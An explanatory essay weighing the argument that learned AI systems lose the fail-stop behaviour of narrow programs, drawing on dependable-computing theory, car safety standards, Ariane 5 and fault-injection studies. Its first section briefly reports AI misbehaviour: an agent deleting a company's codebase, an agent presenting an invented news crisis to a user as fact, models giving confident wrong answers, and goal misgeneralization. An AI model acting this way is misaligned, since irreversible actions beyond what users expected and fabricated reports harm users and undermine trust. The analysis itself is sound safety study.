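# How broader generalization erodes the fail-stop behaviour of narrow machines

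## The argument and its background

Fail-stop behaviour, in the loose sense common in AI safety, is a machine's tendency to halt when something goes wrong instead of carrying on with bad results. Engineers use the term more strictly, for halting on an internal failure before its effects become visible to others. A common argument is that machines lose this tendency as systems that learn from data and handle many tasks replace hand-written programs for single tasks.

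An XML parser and an image classifier illustrate the difference. XML is a text format in which every element that opens must also close, and a parser is a program that reads XML files for other software. If a closing tag is missing, the parser reports a fatal error and stops passing on the contents in the normal way. *XML errors and fatal errors* (Cowan, 1998), a mailing-list post, lists three classes of fault that the XML standard treats as fatal: detectable breaches of the rules of well-formedness, a character encoding that the parser cannot process, and invalid references to entities, which are named pieces of content. A standard image classifier that has learned ten kinds of animal has no such list. Given a picture of a tractor, it still scores each of the ten animals and outputs the one with the highest score as the label, because no step in the arithmetic fails.

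### Terms

The parser is a *narrow programmed system*, a machine whose responses people wrote out for a limited task. Another example is a lift controller that will not move the car while the doors are open. The classifier is a *learned system*, whose responses come from fitting a model to data or reward. A program that learns to play a video game from the score alone is also a learned system.

*Generalization* means producing useful outputs on inputs that were not in the training data, as when the classifier correctly labels a photograph of a dog taken after training ended. People build learned systems for this purpose, since answers already on record can be looked up without a model. Generalization is broader when it covers more kinds of input and more kinds of task. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee report from the US science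 academies, observes that models such as GPT have a much wider scope than anything before them, so the conditions they can handle are harder to define for safety purposes.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in a system's training data and those in which it is used. For instance, models trained on images from particular MRI scanners lose accuracy on images from other scanners. The National Academies trace the shift to three causes. The training data may omit some conditions of use, it may come from a simulation that differs from reality, or cases that were rare in training may become common in use, as when a hospital for military veterans adopts a system trained at a university hospital.

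Shift is a property of a whole population of inputs, whereas an *out-of-distribution (OOD) input* is a single input unlike those in training. A monitor can detect shift without being able to identify any particular input as OOD. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) tested for shift by comparing a sample of training inputs with a sample of new ones, and they note that their method cannot decide whether any given input is in or out of distribution. Distributions also shift constantly and often harmlessly, as they note, so a machine that halted at every shift would rarely run.

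A *silent failure* is a wrong output with no crash, error or warning. *Robust AI*, a chapter of an online textbook on machine learning systems, cites a Tesla on Autopilot that failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky in May 2016 and hit the trailer at speed. Silent failures also occur in LLM agents, programs in which a large language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) counted 108 silent errors and 71 crashes in bug reports about such agents. People had to notice these faults to report them, so the true share of silent ones is probably higher.

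When a system that produces language fails, its output may make the failure look like a normal result. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 incidents in a personal-assistant agent that Wu operates. In one of them, a logging bug saved a web server's error page where the language model expected material for a news digest. An XML parser would very likely have rejected the page, but the model turned the error text into an analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models), and the agent sent this to the user as a routine item. Wu calls this pattern "fail-plausible". The study shows how such a failure can happen but not how common it is, because it covers one system and includes only incidents with a silent phase.

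### The argument in five premises

Writers seldom set the argument out in full. Assembled from its usual parts, it runs as follows.

1. Narrow programmed systems tend to halt when the assumptions behind them break.
2. Learned systems return an output for any input.
3. Broader generalization makes those outputs more capable without making them right.
4. Learned systems do not reliably detect or signal that they are outside their competence.
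5. Halting would usually have been safer.

Therefore, failures that used to be bounded stops become continued action.

The claim that narrow programs stop when they fail can only describe a tendency, because some faults go undetected. Rabanser and colleagues write that in conventional software, the compiler rejects inputs of the wrong type and run-time checks raise warnings or exceptions. When no check catches an error, they add, the software may misbehave without alerting anyone. In 1999, for example, the Mars Polar Lander's software registered the vibration of the unfolding legs as touchdown and shut off the engines early. A hand-written program halts where somebody foresaw a fault and wrote a check for it, or where the underlying system rejects an impossible operation. Engineers inject faults on purpose to study how often real faults trigger such a halt.

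A learned system returns an output for any input. This would be harmless if the system reliably flagged the outputs that should not be trusted, but the fourth premise is that it does not. According to the National Academies report, existing methods have difficulty deciding whether the training data cover a new input well, partly because every image is far from every other when measured in raw pixels, so "coverage" has no clear meaning. Another reason in the report is that a deep network learns to represent only the features its training task requires. If a new kind of object differs from the known kinds in some other way, the network may represent it the same way as a familiar object, and a detector that looks for unusual representations will miss it.

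The third premise is about generalization, and a video game experiment illustrates it best. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error on a numerical reward. In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin worth 10 points. Nothing else earns points. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level, so its skills had carried over to the new levels without the goal of reaching the coin.

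The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization* and contrast it with a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. Their formal test requires that the agent earn low reward in the new setting and that its path be more probable under a model of agents pursuing some reward than under a model of devices pursuing none. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the idea beyond reinforcement learning to any learning framework, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) stresses that it can occur even when the designers specify the goal perfectly. The CoinRun reward, for example, was correct because the agent got its points if and only if it reached the coin.

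Whether halting would have been safer depends on its consequences, which depend on what the machine was doing. *Robust AI* quotes a 2015 US Federal Aviation Administration directive about the Boeing 787. If the plane's four main generator control units had started together, all four would enter failsafe mode at once after 248 days of continuous power. Each unit would be in the state its designers considered safe, but the plane would lose all AC power, whatever the phase of flight.

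This fifth premise turns the argument from a description of how machines have changed into a claim that the change is a loss, because a halted machine usually only withholds its service, while one that carries on can add to the damage with every step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an agent that deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025 as an example of irreversible actions that users had not anticipated.

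### Why unfamiliar situations keep coming

This matters mainly if learned systems often meet unfamiliar conditions. Benjamin Plaut argues that they are bound to in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a 2026 research agenda from the University of California, Berkeley. Developers presumably saw a system behave acceptably in training, he reasons, or they would not have deployed it. If it behaves badly in use, the likely cause is some difference between the two environments. He allows for exceptions, including faults that were present in training but too rare for anyone to notice, and harm caused by interactions between agents that are each safe alone.

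Plaut argues that developers cannot prevent the shift by training on everything, because no training set covers every scenario in a sufficiently general environment, and because the world changes, so an agent may meet a situation that was not possible when its training ended. This argument is convincing for what the National Academies call open worlds, where new objects and behaviour keep appearing. It is much weaker for a closed world that engineers have fully mapped and modelled, such as a fenced-off cell in a factory.

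Plaut argues against the more ambitious hope that a system might always generalize correctly, even under distribution shift. He gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on a counter holding only mugs and ingredients. If a vase later appears on the counter, breaking it could be good, bad or neutral, and all three answers fit the training data equally well. A cleverer learner would do no better with the same data, because the data don't contain the necessary information. Adding vases to the training data would solve the problem for vases but not for other unfamiliar objects.

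The example is a little too convenient, though, because a robot that had also learned from a large body of human writing, as many current systems do, would have ample reason to leave the vase alone. Ambiguity would remain in cases that the writing does not cover or on which it contradicts itself. Plaut's argument shows that such cases will exist somewhere, but not how often a broadly trained system will encounter one, and the argument's practical importance depends on that frequency.

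Plaut argues that constant supervision would work no better, because people are too few and too slow to approve every action of every deployed system, and an AI supervisor may also misgeneralize. He concludes that developers should accept distribution shift as inevitable and train agents to recognize unfamiliar situations, then ask for help or fall back on a safe action. In effect, he wants training to restore the stopping behaviour that the parser had by design.

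### A weak version and a strong version

People who invoke the argument may mean either of two claims. The weak version, which is the textbook one, is that learned systems lack a built-in stop. *Robust AI* opens by contrasting a server that crashes and an application that shows an error with a diagnosis system that returns a wrong classification without warning. Rabanser and colleagues start from the same contrast and point out that machine learning pipelines rarely inspect incoming data for signs of shift. In this version, the problem lies in how people build these systems, so someone who accepts the claim can try to add the missing checks. The obvious check is a detector that makes the system refuse to operate outside its intended conditions. But the National Academies warn that a detector with a learned component will also make errors.

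The strong version of the argument, that more capability means less stopping, has an older root in discussions of robustness. Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, proposed measuring a system's behaviour in new situations along two axes, roughly capability and alignment with the intended objective, instead of on a single scale from fragile to robust. A system low on both breaks, while one high only on capability competently pursues the wrong thing. Mikulik suggested that for some systems total confusion would be preferable to this. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the reasoning for an agent that plans using one model to predict the results of its actions and another to score them. If the scoring model is biased, a better predictive model makes the agent plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

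These arguments address the harm of not stopping but leave open whether capable systems stop less often. The best-known evidence on that question comes from language models. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) sorted the answers of 32 models as correct, incorrect or avoidant. The early models often avoided the question. Larger models with more training to follow instructions were right more often, but they gave plausible wrong answers much more often, where earlier models would have given no usable answer.

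Two details of the study complicate the lesson. Its newest GPT model is GPT-4, from 2023, so it documents a trend only up to that year and doesn't show how current systems behave. It also counts rambling text that happened not to answer the question as avoidance, along with proper refusals. Some of the avoidance that disappeared as the models improved was therefore incompetence that had the same effect as a safeguard, much as it does when the CoinRun agent gets stuck. Incompetence doesn't reliably prevent harm, because a confused robot arm may flail instead of freezing.

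Anyone defending the strong version must also specify the kind of breadth. Langosco and colleagues hold that an agent needs fairly diverse training before it can misgeneralize a goal, since without it the agent tends to memorize action sequences that fail in new levels. Yet when they placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents became far better at going for the coin. Variety in the obstacles had produced an agent that could run competently past the coin, and a little variety in the coin's position largely corrected this.

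## Fail-stop, fail-safe and fail-operational design

Long before machine learning existed, engineers had developed and named several ways for a machine to respond when something goes wrong. Fail-stop is one of them.

### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. For example, if a programmer mistypes a constant, the typo is a fault. It lies dormant until the program reaches that line and puts a wrong number in memory, which is an error. The system fails if that number reaches the user, but not if the program overwrites it before using it.

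The chain continues upwards, because the failure of a part is a fault in the system that contains it. A failed sensor is a fault in the car, but the car need not fail if a second sensor takes over. Fault-tolerant design tries to break the chain before the outermost system fails.

"Silent failure" has different meanings in dependable computing and machine learning. Avižienis and colleagues use it for a system that delivers nothing. In machine learning, it refers to a wrong output given without warning, which they would class as an unsignalled content failure.

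### How voting approximates a fail-stop processor

Schlichting and Schneider (1983), in *Fail-Stop Processors*, described a processor that halts in response to any internal failure, before the effects become visible. A year later Schneider, in *Byzantine Generals in Action* (1984), spelled out three properties that such a processor must have:

- **Halt on failure.** The processor halts instead of making an erroneous change of state that other processors could see.
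- **Failure status.** Any processor can detect that another has failed and has therefore halted.
- **Stable storage.** Part of the processor's storage survives every failure, and the other processors can always read it. The rest is lost.

Halting is only one of the three properties, and Schneider points out that it is not enough for a system that must produce its outputs on time. The other two let the remaining processors notice the halt, read the saved work and continue it. If a job needs N processors and must survive f failures, the designer installs N + f. So fail-stop processors were originally parts for building systems that keep running.

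No real processor has these properties. A broken one may do anything, including sending different values to different neighbours, which engineers call a Byzantine failure. No finite amount of hardware can rule this out completely, since enough failures would also disable the parts that do the checking. Schneider therefore designed an approximation, the *k-fail-stop processor*, which behaves like the ideal unless k + 1 or more of its components fail. It works like this:

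1. Ordinary processors, k + 1 of them, run the same program with synchronised clocks, so that all healthy copies make the same request at the same time.
2. A further 2k + 1 storage processes, each on a different processor, hold copies of the stable storage. The program copies can make their results visible to other processors only by writing there.
3. A program copy that wants to write sends its request to all the storage processes through an agreement protocol. The protocol ensures that the healthy storage processes agree on what the copy requested, even if a faulty copy tries to tell them different things.
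4. Each storage process waits long enough for every copy's request to arrive and then compares them. If it has exactly one request from each of the k + 1 copies, and all are identical, it writes the value.
5. If a request is missing or different, the storage process marks the whole unit as failed, accepts no more writes and sends every program copy a message to halt.
6. Other processors learn of the halt by reading the failure mark. They recover the saved work by taking the value on which at least k + 1 storage processes agree.

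To guard against a single failure (k = 1), the design needs two copies of the program and three of the storage. The numbers differ because detecting a wrong value takes fewer copies than correcting it. When two program copies disagree, at least one is wrong, but nothing shows which, so the unit can only halt. The storage has to keep giving the right value after a failure, so a majority of its copies must still be correct.

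This means that a fail-stop design sometimes needs fewer processors than majority voting. For a job that needs ten processors and must survive one failure, tripling everything and letting the majority decide takes 30 processors. By Schneider's formula, the fail-stop design takes 25 if three machines can hold the storage for all eleven units, but 55 if every storage process needs its own machine. The fail-stop design also loses time whenever one processor takes over from another, which may rule it out where deadlines are tight. Schneider thought the approximation might be too expensive for all but the most demanding uses.

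The weak point is the comparison in step 4. It reveals a failure only when copies of the same program produce different results, and two healthy processors that execute the same bug will produce the same result. Avižienis and colleagues therefore consider identical copies suitable against physical faults, on the assumption that hardware components fail independently. Against design faults that recur reliably, they call for versions designed and built by separate teams. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the vocabulary of the car industry's standard ISO 26262, gives an example with two temperature sensors. The system switches to a safe state if their readings differ by 5 °C or more, but it keeps running if both sensors go wrong in the same way, because their readings stay close together.

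### Fail-fast modules

Software can also catch errors without comparing copies. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, Gray (1985) recommended software modules that check themselves. A *fail-fast* module either functions correctly or detects the fault, signals it and stops. Programmers achieve this by having the module routinely check all its inputs, intermediate results, outputs and data structures. The XML parser that rejects a file with a missing tag works similarly. A fail-fast module stops only for faults that its checks detect, and fault-injection experiments, including some on the Postgres database, have tested such checks.

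Gray, like Schneider, wanted faulty parts to stop so that the system as a whole could keep running. Each module has a spare that takes over its work. An early mathematical model by John von Neumann needed 20,000-fold redundancy to make a reliable machine from unreliable parts, because a failure anywhere brought down the whole machine. Gray argued that a factor of two is enough if each module keeps its failures from spreading. Tandem's hardware record supports this. Gray estimated that more than 2,000 systems had about 50,000 hardware faults over seven months, of which fewer than one in a thousand interrupted service.

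A spare can help against some software bugs, even though it runs the same software. Gray conjectured that most bugs left in mature programs are transient. They depend on a rare accident of timing or a passing hardware condition, so the same operation usually succeeds when the spare retries it from a clean state. Gray called these *Heisenbugs*, and called the ones that recur every time *Bohrbugs*. A spare doesn't help against a Bohrbug, because it receives the same input and stops as well.

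### Terms for what happens to the whole system

When a computer controls something that moves, the state in which that thing is left matters more than whether the computer stops. Engineers have several terms for the possible outcomes but use them inconsistently. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2022) reviewed publications on cars and found many that used the terms without defining them. Among those that did define them, some used "fail-operational" for a system that keeps its full function after a fault, while others used it for a system that keeps just enough function to reach a safe stop. They also found a work from outside the car industry that reserves "fail-safe" for a system designed not to fail.

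Their own taxonomy asks four questions. Is a fault present? Is the system still in a safe state, meaning one without unreasonable risk? Does it still provide its specified function? And does it do so with at least its nominal performance, the level expected of a fault-free system? For a combination of faults f, they combine the second and third answers into a number o(f). It is 1 if the system is safe and functioning, 0 if it is safe but no longer functioning, and −1 otherwise. Writing p(f) for the performance still available and p₀ for nominal performance, the definitions are:

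- **Fail-unsafe:** o(f) = −1. The system cannot maintain a safe state.
- **Fail-safe:** o(f) = 0. The system gives up its function and moves to a well-defined condition that keeps it safe.
- **Fail-degraded:** o(f) = 1 and p(f) < p₀. The system stays safe and keeps its function at reduced performance.
- **Fail-operational:** o(f) = 1 and p(f) ≥ p₀. The system stays safe and works as well as before.

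The well-defined condition of a fail-safe system need not be a freeze. Many level crossings, for example, lower their barriers when the power fails.

*Fail-silent* usually describes a component that gives no output after a failure. This is a weaker guarantee than fail-stop, since other components may not be able to distinguish a failed component from a slow one, and nothing preserves the failed component's work. Stolte and colleagues leave the term out, partly because published work does not distinguish it clearly from fail-safe. They also doubt that a system can be truly silent, because other components can get information from the silence of one that normally transmits all the time.

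| Design | What it guarantees after a fault it covers | What it requires | What it costs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-stop | No wrong result reaches other processors, which can detect the halt and read the saved work | Error detection, storage that survives, other processors to take over | Extra processors, an agreement protocol for each write, delay during takeover | Computing: a group of processors that shares out the work of a halted member |
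| Fail-silent | No output | Error detection, and neighbours that can manage without the output | Loss of the component's function | Cars: a control unit that stops transmitting on the vehicle's network |
| Fail-safe | A safe state without the function | A safe state that the system can reach with whatever still works | Loss of service, including after false alarms | Railways: a track circuit that turns the signal red when it loses power |
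| Fail-degraded | The function at reduced performance | Enough working capacity to stay safe | Slower or more limited service, some spare capacity | Cars: an engine's "limp-home" mode |
| Fail-operational | The function at full performance | Redundant parts that do not all fail together | Duplicate hardware, and much more design and testing | Aircraft: flight-control computers that outvote a failed unit |

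A railway track circuit shows how simple fail-safe design can be when a safe state is easy to reach. A current flows through the rails to a relay, and the signal can show green only while the relay has power. A train's wheels short-circuit the rails and cut off the relay's power, which turns the signal red. A broken wire or a flat battery has the same effect. Approaching trains can then stop and wait.

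An aircraft in flight cannot simply stop when its control computer fails. *Design and Analysis of a Fault Tolerant Computer for Aircraft Control*, a paper from the late 1970s, describes SIFT, a computer that must keep working when its parts fail. Its designers made no assumptions about how a part might fail and distinguished only between failed and working units. Earlier research had concentrated on simple faults, such as a line stuck at one or zero, but the integrated circuits of the time could fail in far subtler ways.

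Stolte and colleagues apply each of these labels to a system under a particular combination of faults, not to the system alone. In their example of electronic steering, two motors, A and B, move the same steering rack. When A develops a fault, it applies no force, so A is fail-safe. A behaves this way however strong B is, but the label for the steering as a whole depends on B. If B alone can supply all the force the application requires, the steering is fail-operational. If B can supply less than that, but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded, and if B is too weak even for that, it is fail-unsafe.

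### Cars with no driver to fall back on

For a long time, car makers could let electronic aids switch themselves off. If stability control detects a fault, for example, it shuts down and lights a warning. Shutdown is a safe state because a driver is already at the wheel and can carry on without the aid.

Automation gradually removes that person. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), lists who must respond when an automated system can no longer cope. The driver must respond at Levels 1 and 2 of driving automation, a user who has to be ready to take over at Level 3, and the system itself at Levels 4 and 5. If a Level 4 car switched off its automation on a motorway, nobody would be steering it. To stop safely, it must keep steering, braking and detecting obstacles until it comes to rest, so some of its parts have to be fail-operational for the car as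 a whole to be fail-safe.

Stolte and colleagues describe a German research design, Safe Halt, that shows how much has to keep working after a failure. During normal driving, the main software plans both the intended path and an emergency path that ends in a suitable stopping place. A separate program keeps the emergency path ready and uses its own obstacle detection to adjust the car's speed along that path to avoid collisions. If the main software fails, a selector passes control to the emergency plan, and the steering and brakes carry it out. The selector must be fail-operational because it has no backup.

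The state the car ends up in is called a *minimal risk condition*. The term comes from J3016, the engineering association SAE's document defining the levels of automation. ISO 21448 defines it as a vehicle state that reduces risk when the car cannot complete a trip, and treats it as the counterpart of a safe state. However, Stolte and colleagues point out that a minimal risk condition is not necessarily safe, because a car may reach the least risky condition available and still pose more risk than people accept.

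The difference matters when a car stops in a lane of moving traffic, as incidents with robotaxis have shown. A commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society proposes splitting the term "minimal risk condition" in two. The *attainable* minimal risk condition is the best state that the automated system can reach as it currently is. The *expected* minimal risk condition is the state that a properly working system could reach with the same vehicle on the same road. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, both may be a stop in the lane. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors and the system cannot tell whether the way to the hard shoulder is clear, the attainable condition may be a stop in the lane, even though a working system could still have brought the vehicle to the shoulder. The system has then failed, even though it stopped as well as it could. Without this distinction,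 any system that always managed some kind of stop would qualify as Level 4, no matter where it stopped. According to the commentary, the line between the automated system and the rest of the car is hard to draw, for instance in the case of the brakes.

### Ariane 5: a shutdown that worked as specified

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 39 seconds into its flight sequence because its guidance units had shut themselves down. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to one line of arithmetic in software reused from Ariane 4.

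Ariane 5 had two identical guidance units, one active and one on standby. In each, a routine for aligning the instruments before launch kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On Ariane 4 this allowed a quick restart if the countdown stopped at the last moment, but on Ariane 5 it served no purpose. The routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can hold values only up to 32,767. The number stayed well below that limit on Ariane 4 but exceeded it on Ariane 5, which built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

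The processor detected the overflow and raised an exception. The specification required a guidance unit to respond by reporting the failure, storing its details in memory and shutting the processor down. The standby unit did so first, and the active unit, running the same software and measuring the same motion, followed about 0.05 seconds later. The active unit then sent the main computer mostly diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The main computer swung the engine nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the air forces tore the rocket apart.

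The guidance unit was only partly fail-stop by Schneider's criteria. It halted, but the data it sent afterwards reached another computer and did harm there. It saved a record of the failure, but the record could not help it resume work, because a rocket's attitude is too difficult to recalculate in flight after a shutdown. Strict fail-stop behaviour would have removed the false data but not saved the mission, since no healthy unit remained to take over. The overflow was what Gray calls a Bohrbug, which an identical spare does not protect against.

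A guidance unit can count as fail-safe under Stolte and colleagues' definitions only if the rest of the rocket stays safe without it, and a rocket in its first minute of flight does not stay safe without guidance. But whether a halt counts as safe also depends on which losses one includes. ISO 26262 counts only harm to people, not damage to property. The rocket destroyed itself as designed when it began to break up, and the debris fell on swamp and savanna. By the ISO measure, the launcher may well have ended in a safe state, although the mission was a total loss.

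The board blamed a habit of planning only for random hardware failures. Switching off a component and using the spare makes sense if the component has broken at random, but here the rule switched off two healthy units because of a design error they shared. The board thought the units could have kept supplying their best estimates of the rocket's attitude, and it recommended that no sensor be allowed to stop sending such data. The European Space Agency's corrective measures included changing the processor so that it would no longer shut down when it detected a fault (ESA, 1996).

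The case supports the first premise of the argument about learned systems, because a hand-written program halted when it met conditions its designers had not had in mind. It counts against the fifth premise, because halting was the worst thing the program could have done. The overflow was in a calculation that no longer mattered, so carrying on would probably have been harmless. This was partly luck, since an overflow in the attitude calculation itself could have made the "best estimate" badly wrong.

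### Malfunction and insufficient function

Schlichting and Schneider defined fail-stop for internal failures, where something in the machine has stopped working as it should. ISO 26262, the car industry's main safety standard, has a similar scope. It covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, on the assumption that their intended function is safe. The first edition's scope, as reproduced by BSI, the British standards body, expressly excludes the systems' nominal performance.

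ISO wrote a second standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that remain when a system is free of such faults. These hazards come from a *functional insufficiency*, which is either an incomplete specification or technology that is not capable enough. A *triggering condition* on the road then exposes it. In one of ISO's examples, an automatic braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes, though every component may be working as built. ISO says such causes, including an inability to perceive the surroundings correctly or to cope with varied sensor inputs, are particularly relevant to machine learning.

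The boundary between the two standards is partly a convention. ISO acknowledges that one could regard functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, and Avižienis and colleagues would call the needless braking a failure, because they judge a service by the system's purpose as well as its written specification. The Ariane software could fall on either side of the boundary, since its processors worked but the specification for the guidance units omitted the new rocket's trajectory.

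Calling a system fail-stop, fail-safe or fail-operational does not make the problem any easier to detect. Suppose an engineer runs the ten-animal image classifier as a k-fail-stop processor and gives it a picture of a tractor. Every copy of the program computes the same ten scores and sends a request to store the same animal's name. The storage processes accept the requests because they are identical. This comparison correctly establishes that the arithmetic was sound, but it does not detect that the answer is wrong. Safe Halt has a similar limit because its selector chooses between plans according to the health of the subsystems. If the perception software is working normally but misreads the road, nothing triggers the selector to switch.

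By the strict definition, the XML parser is not fail-stop either, because when it rejects a file with a missing tag, the parser is working correctly and the fault is in the file. Most of what AI safety writers call fail-stop behaviour in narrow programs is this kind of rejection, and it depends on a rule that separates acceptable inputs from the rest. ISO 21448 similarly allows a car's driver or system to fall back to a minimal risk condition on detecting a functional insufficiency, even if nothing has broken, for example when the car leaves the conditions it was designed for. Both responses depend on detecting the problem. The XML standard defines which files the parser must reject, but a runtime monitor for the classifier has to estimate which photographs the classifier can handle.

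## Whether narrow programs really halt

The argument's first premise is that narrow programs tend to halt when their assumptions no longer hold. Experiments on faulty programs and the history of real failures show how far this is true.

### What makes a program stop

Take a program that calculates a drug dose from a patient's weight in kilograms and runs a pump to deliver it. Several mechanisms can stop it, but each has gaps.

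| Mechanism | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Type check: is the input the right kind of data? | A weight entered as "seventy" | A weight of 154, typed in pounds |
| Range check: is the value within set limits? | A weight of −5 or 7,000 | Any wrong weight within the limits |
| Assertion: does a condition that should always be true hold at this point? | A negative dose | A positive dose that is twice what it should be |
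| Interlock: is the equipment in a state that permits the action? | Pumping with the door open | Pumping the wrong drug with the door closed |
| Trap: can the processor and operating system carry out this operation? | Dividing a whole number by zero, on many processors | Dividing a decimal number by zero, which usually gives "infinity" |

A failed check often raises an *exception*, a signal that interrupts the program and passes control to any code the programmers wrote to handle it. If they wrote none, the program ends. But the handling code may substitute a default value and let the program continue, so an exception does not guarantee a stop.

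Every row except the last depends on somebody foreseeing the problem. Traps can stop a program even when nobody foresaw it, as when a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed Windows computers around the world in July 2024.

Some operations, such as reading or writing past the end of a list in memory, have no defined result, and what happens next depends on the programming language. Rinard, Cadar and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing*, explain that languages such as Java check for this and raise an exception. An ordinary compiler for the language C adds no check, so the program reads or overwrites whatever comes next in memory. It may then crash, loop forever or carry on with corrupted data. If an attacker supplied the data, the program may run the attacker's code.

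The weight in pounds passes every check in the table. It is a number, it is within the limits, it leads to a positive dose, and the pump door is closed. The number is wrong for this patient, but the program cannot detect that because it receives only the number.

### How often bugs lead to a clean halt

Many fault-tolerant systems assume that faulty programs are fail-stop. In 1998 two computer scientists at the University of Michigan tested this assumption on Postgres, a large database program with many error checks. Postgres normally prints a warning about a minor error and continues, but they changed it to halt at any warning.

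The researchers simulated a complete workstation so they could repeat a run exactly. They ran the same workload with and without faults and compared the contents of memory and disk at matching points. Of their 13 types of fault, two flipped random bits in memory and four altered machine instructions. The other seven imitated common programming mistakes, such as forgetting to set a variable's initial value or running a loop one time too many. For each type, they collected 50 runs in which the fault took effect, 650 in all.

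In 55% of the runs, Postgres or the operating system detected an error and halted the program. In 44%, Postgres ran to completion, and in 1% it went into an endless loop. By the researchers' count, the completed runs left no wrong data on disk, so running to completion was not necessarily bad.

Worse, in 46 runs, 7% of the total and about one in eight of those that halted, Postgres wrote wrong data to disk before it stopped. Loops with one step too many or too few caused the most of these late halts, 8 in 50 runs, while errors in the locks that coordinate access to data caused none. The median run executed 4.3 million instructions after the fault took effect, compared with 13.8 million, about a quarter of the whole workload, among runs that damaged the disk.

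Databases can repair some of this damage because they group changes into *transactions*, each of which takes effect either completely or not at all. When the researchers undid the transactions in progress at the time of the crash, the number of runs with wrong data on disk fell from 46 to 15, or 2%.

Chandra (2000), in *An Evaluation of the Recovery-Related Properties of Software Faults*, extended the work to a text editor and a spreadsheet as well as Postgres. All three are hand-written programs for limited tasks. This time the percentages refer only to runs in which the fault caused a crash or a wrong output, about 3–4% of all runs with an injected fault. In these runs, Postgres finished with a wrong result and no detected error 6% of the time, the editor 8–9% and the spreadsheet 22%. Chandra attributes the spreadsheet's high figure to its very few error checks.

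Whether a halt is clean also depends on how often a program saves its work. When the programs used their own saving methods, bad data survived in 7% of failed Postgres runs and about a quarter of the other programs' failed runs. When Chandra added a general-purpose tool that saved a program's entire state just before every visible output, the share rose to 40% for Postgres and about half for the editor and the spreadsheet. Frequent saving gives the checks less time to catch an error before it becomes permanent, and saving the entire state makes the saved data more likely to include the error.

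Faults in the operating system did much less damage. When the programs used their own ways of saving, bad data survived in 1–4% of failed runs. According to Chandra, this is because an operating system affects a program mainly through a fixed set of calls, which its developers have tested well and filled with error checks.

These experiments put bugs inside a program and left its surroundings alone, whereas the first premise is about assumptions that fail because the world has changed. A bug often causes an error that a check or trap can catch, as when a corrupted memory address points to memory the program is not allowed to use. A change in the world may cause no such error. If a clerk enters the wrong account number and that account exists, Postgres will record the payment without raising an error.

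The 55% figure therefore probably overestimates how often such a program would halt in unfamiliar conditions. The setup also made halting more likely, because Postgres stopped even at warnings and most runs contained five faults, any of which could set off a check.

### Programs that carried on in the wrong situation

The expert systems of the 1980s show how a narrow program can keep running outside its field. They applied hundreds or thousands of if–then rules that their builders had drawn from human specialists. The medical program Mycin, for instance, used rules that linked symptoms to diseases and could recommend treatment. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, note that it had no model of health or of how a disease causes symptoms. They also write that most practical systems of the time concentrated on a single task but often did not specify the limits of their knowledge.

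Doctors customarily deal with such limits by referring the patient to another specialist. Bobrow and colleagues wanted the builders of expert systems to work out with the experts when the knowledge would no longer apply. When a system lacked such conditions, people had to find the gaps in its knowledge. At the Digital Equipment Corporation, a system called R1 worked out which parts a customer's computer order needed. Staff sorted reported problems into categories, including incorrect and incomplete knowledge, and had the rules repaired. R1 grew from about 750 rules to about 3,500 and came to handle over 97% of orders for one family of computers.

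Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, call this weakness *brittleness*. An expert system performs at a high level until it reaches the edge of its knowledge, then drops to what they call "ultimate incompetence". They imagine a program for diagnosing skin diseases that receives a description of a ten-year-old car with reddish spots and diagnoses measles. A real program could make this mistake because a rule applies whenever its conditions match the data, even if nobody thought to add the condition that the patient must be a living thing.

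The program would diagnose the car much as the ten-animal image classifier labels a tractor. But if the car had no spots, perhaps no rule would match and the program would reach no conclusion, whereas the classifier always picks an animal. So a rule-based program can fail to reach a conclusion in an unfamiliar case even if nobody designed it to, but only if the case does not resemble a familiar one.

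Lenat and Feigenbaum wanted to broaden programs by adding layers of general knowledge. An engineer who faces an unfamiliar circuit can fall back on general electronics, or on the habit of turning things off and on again, and they wanted programs to have similar fallbacks. In the strong version of the argument about learned systems, breadth is the problem. The two views are compatible, because a program with the general knowledge that cars don't catch diseases would avoid diagnosing a car with one, but would be no better at stopping when that general knowledge also ran out.

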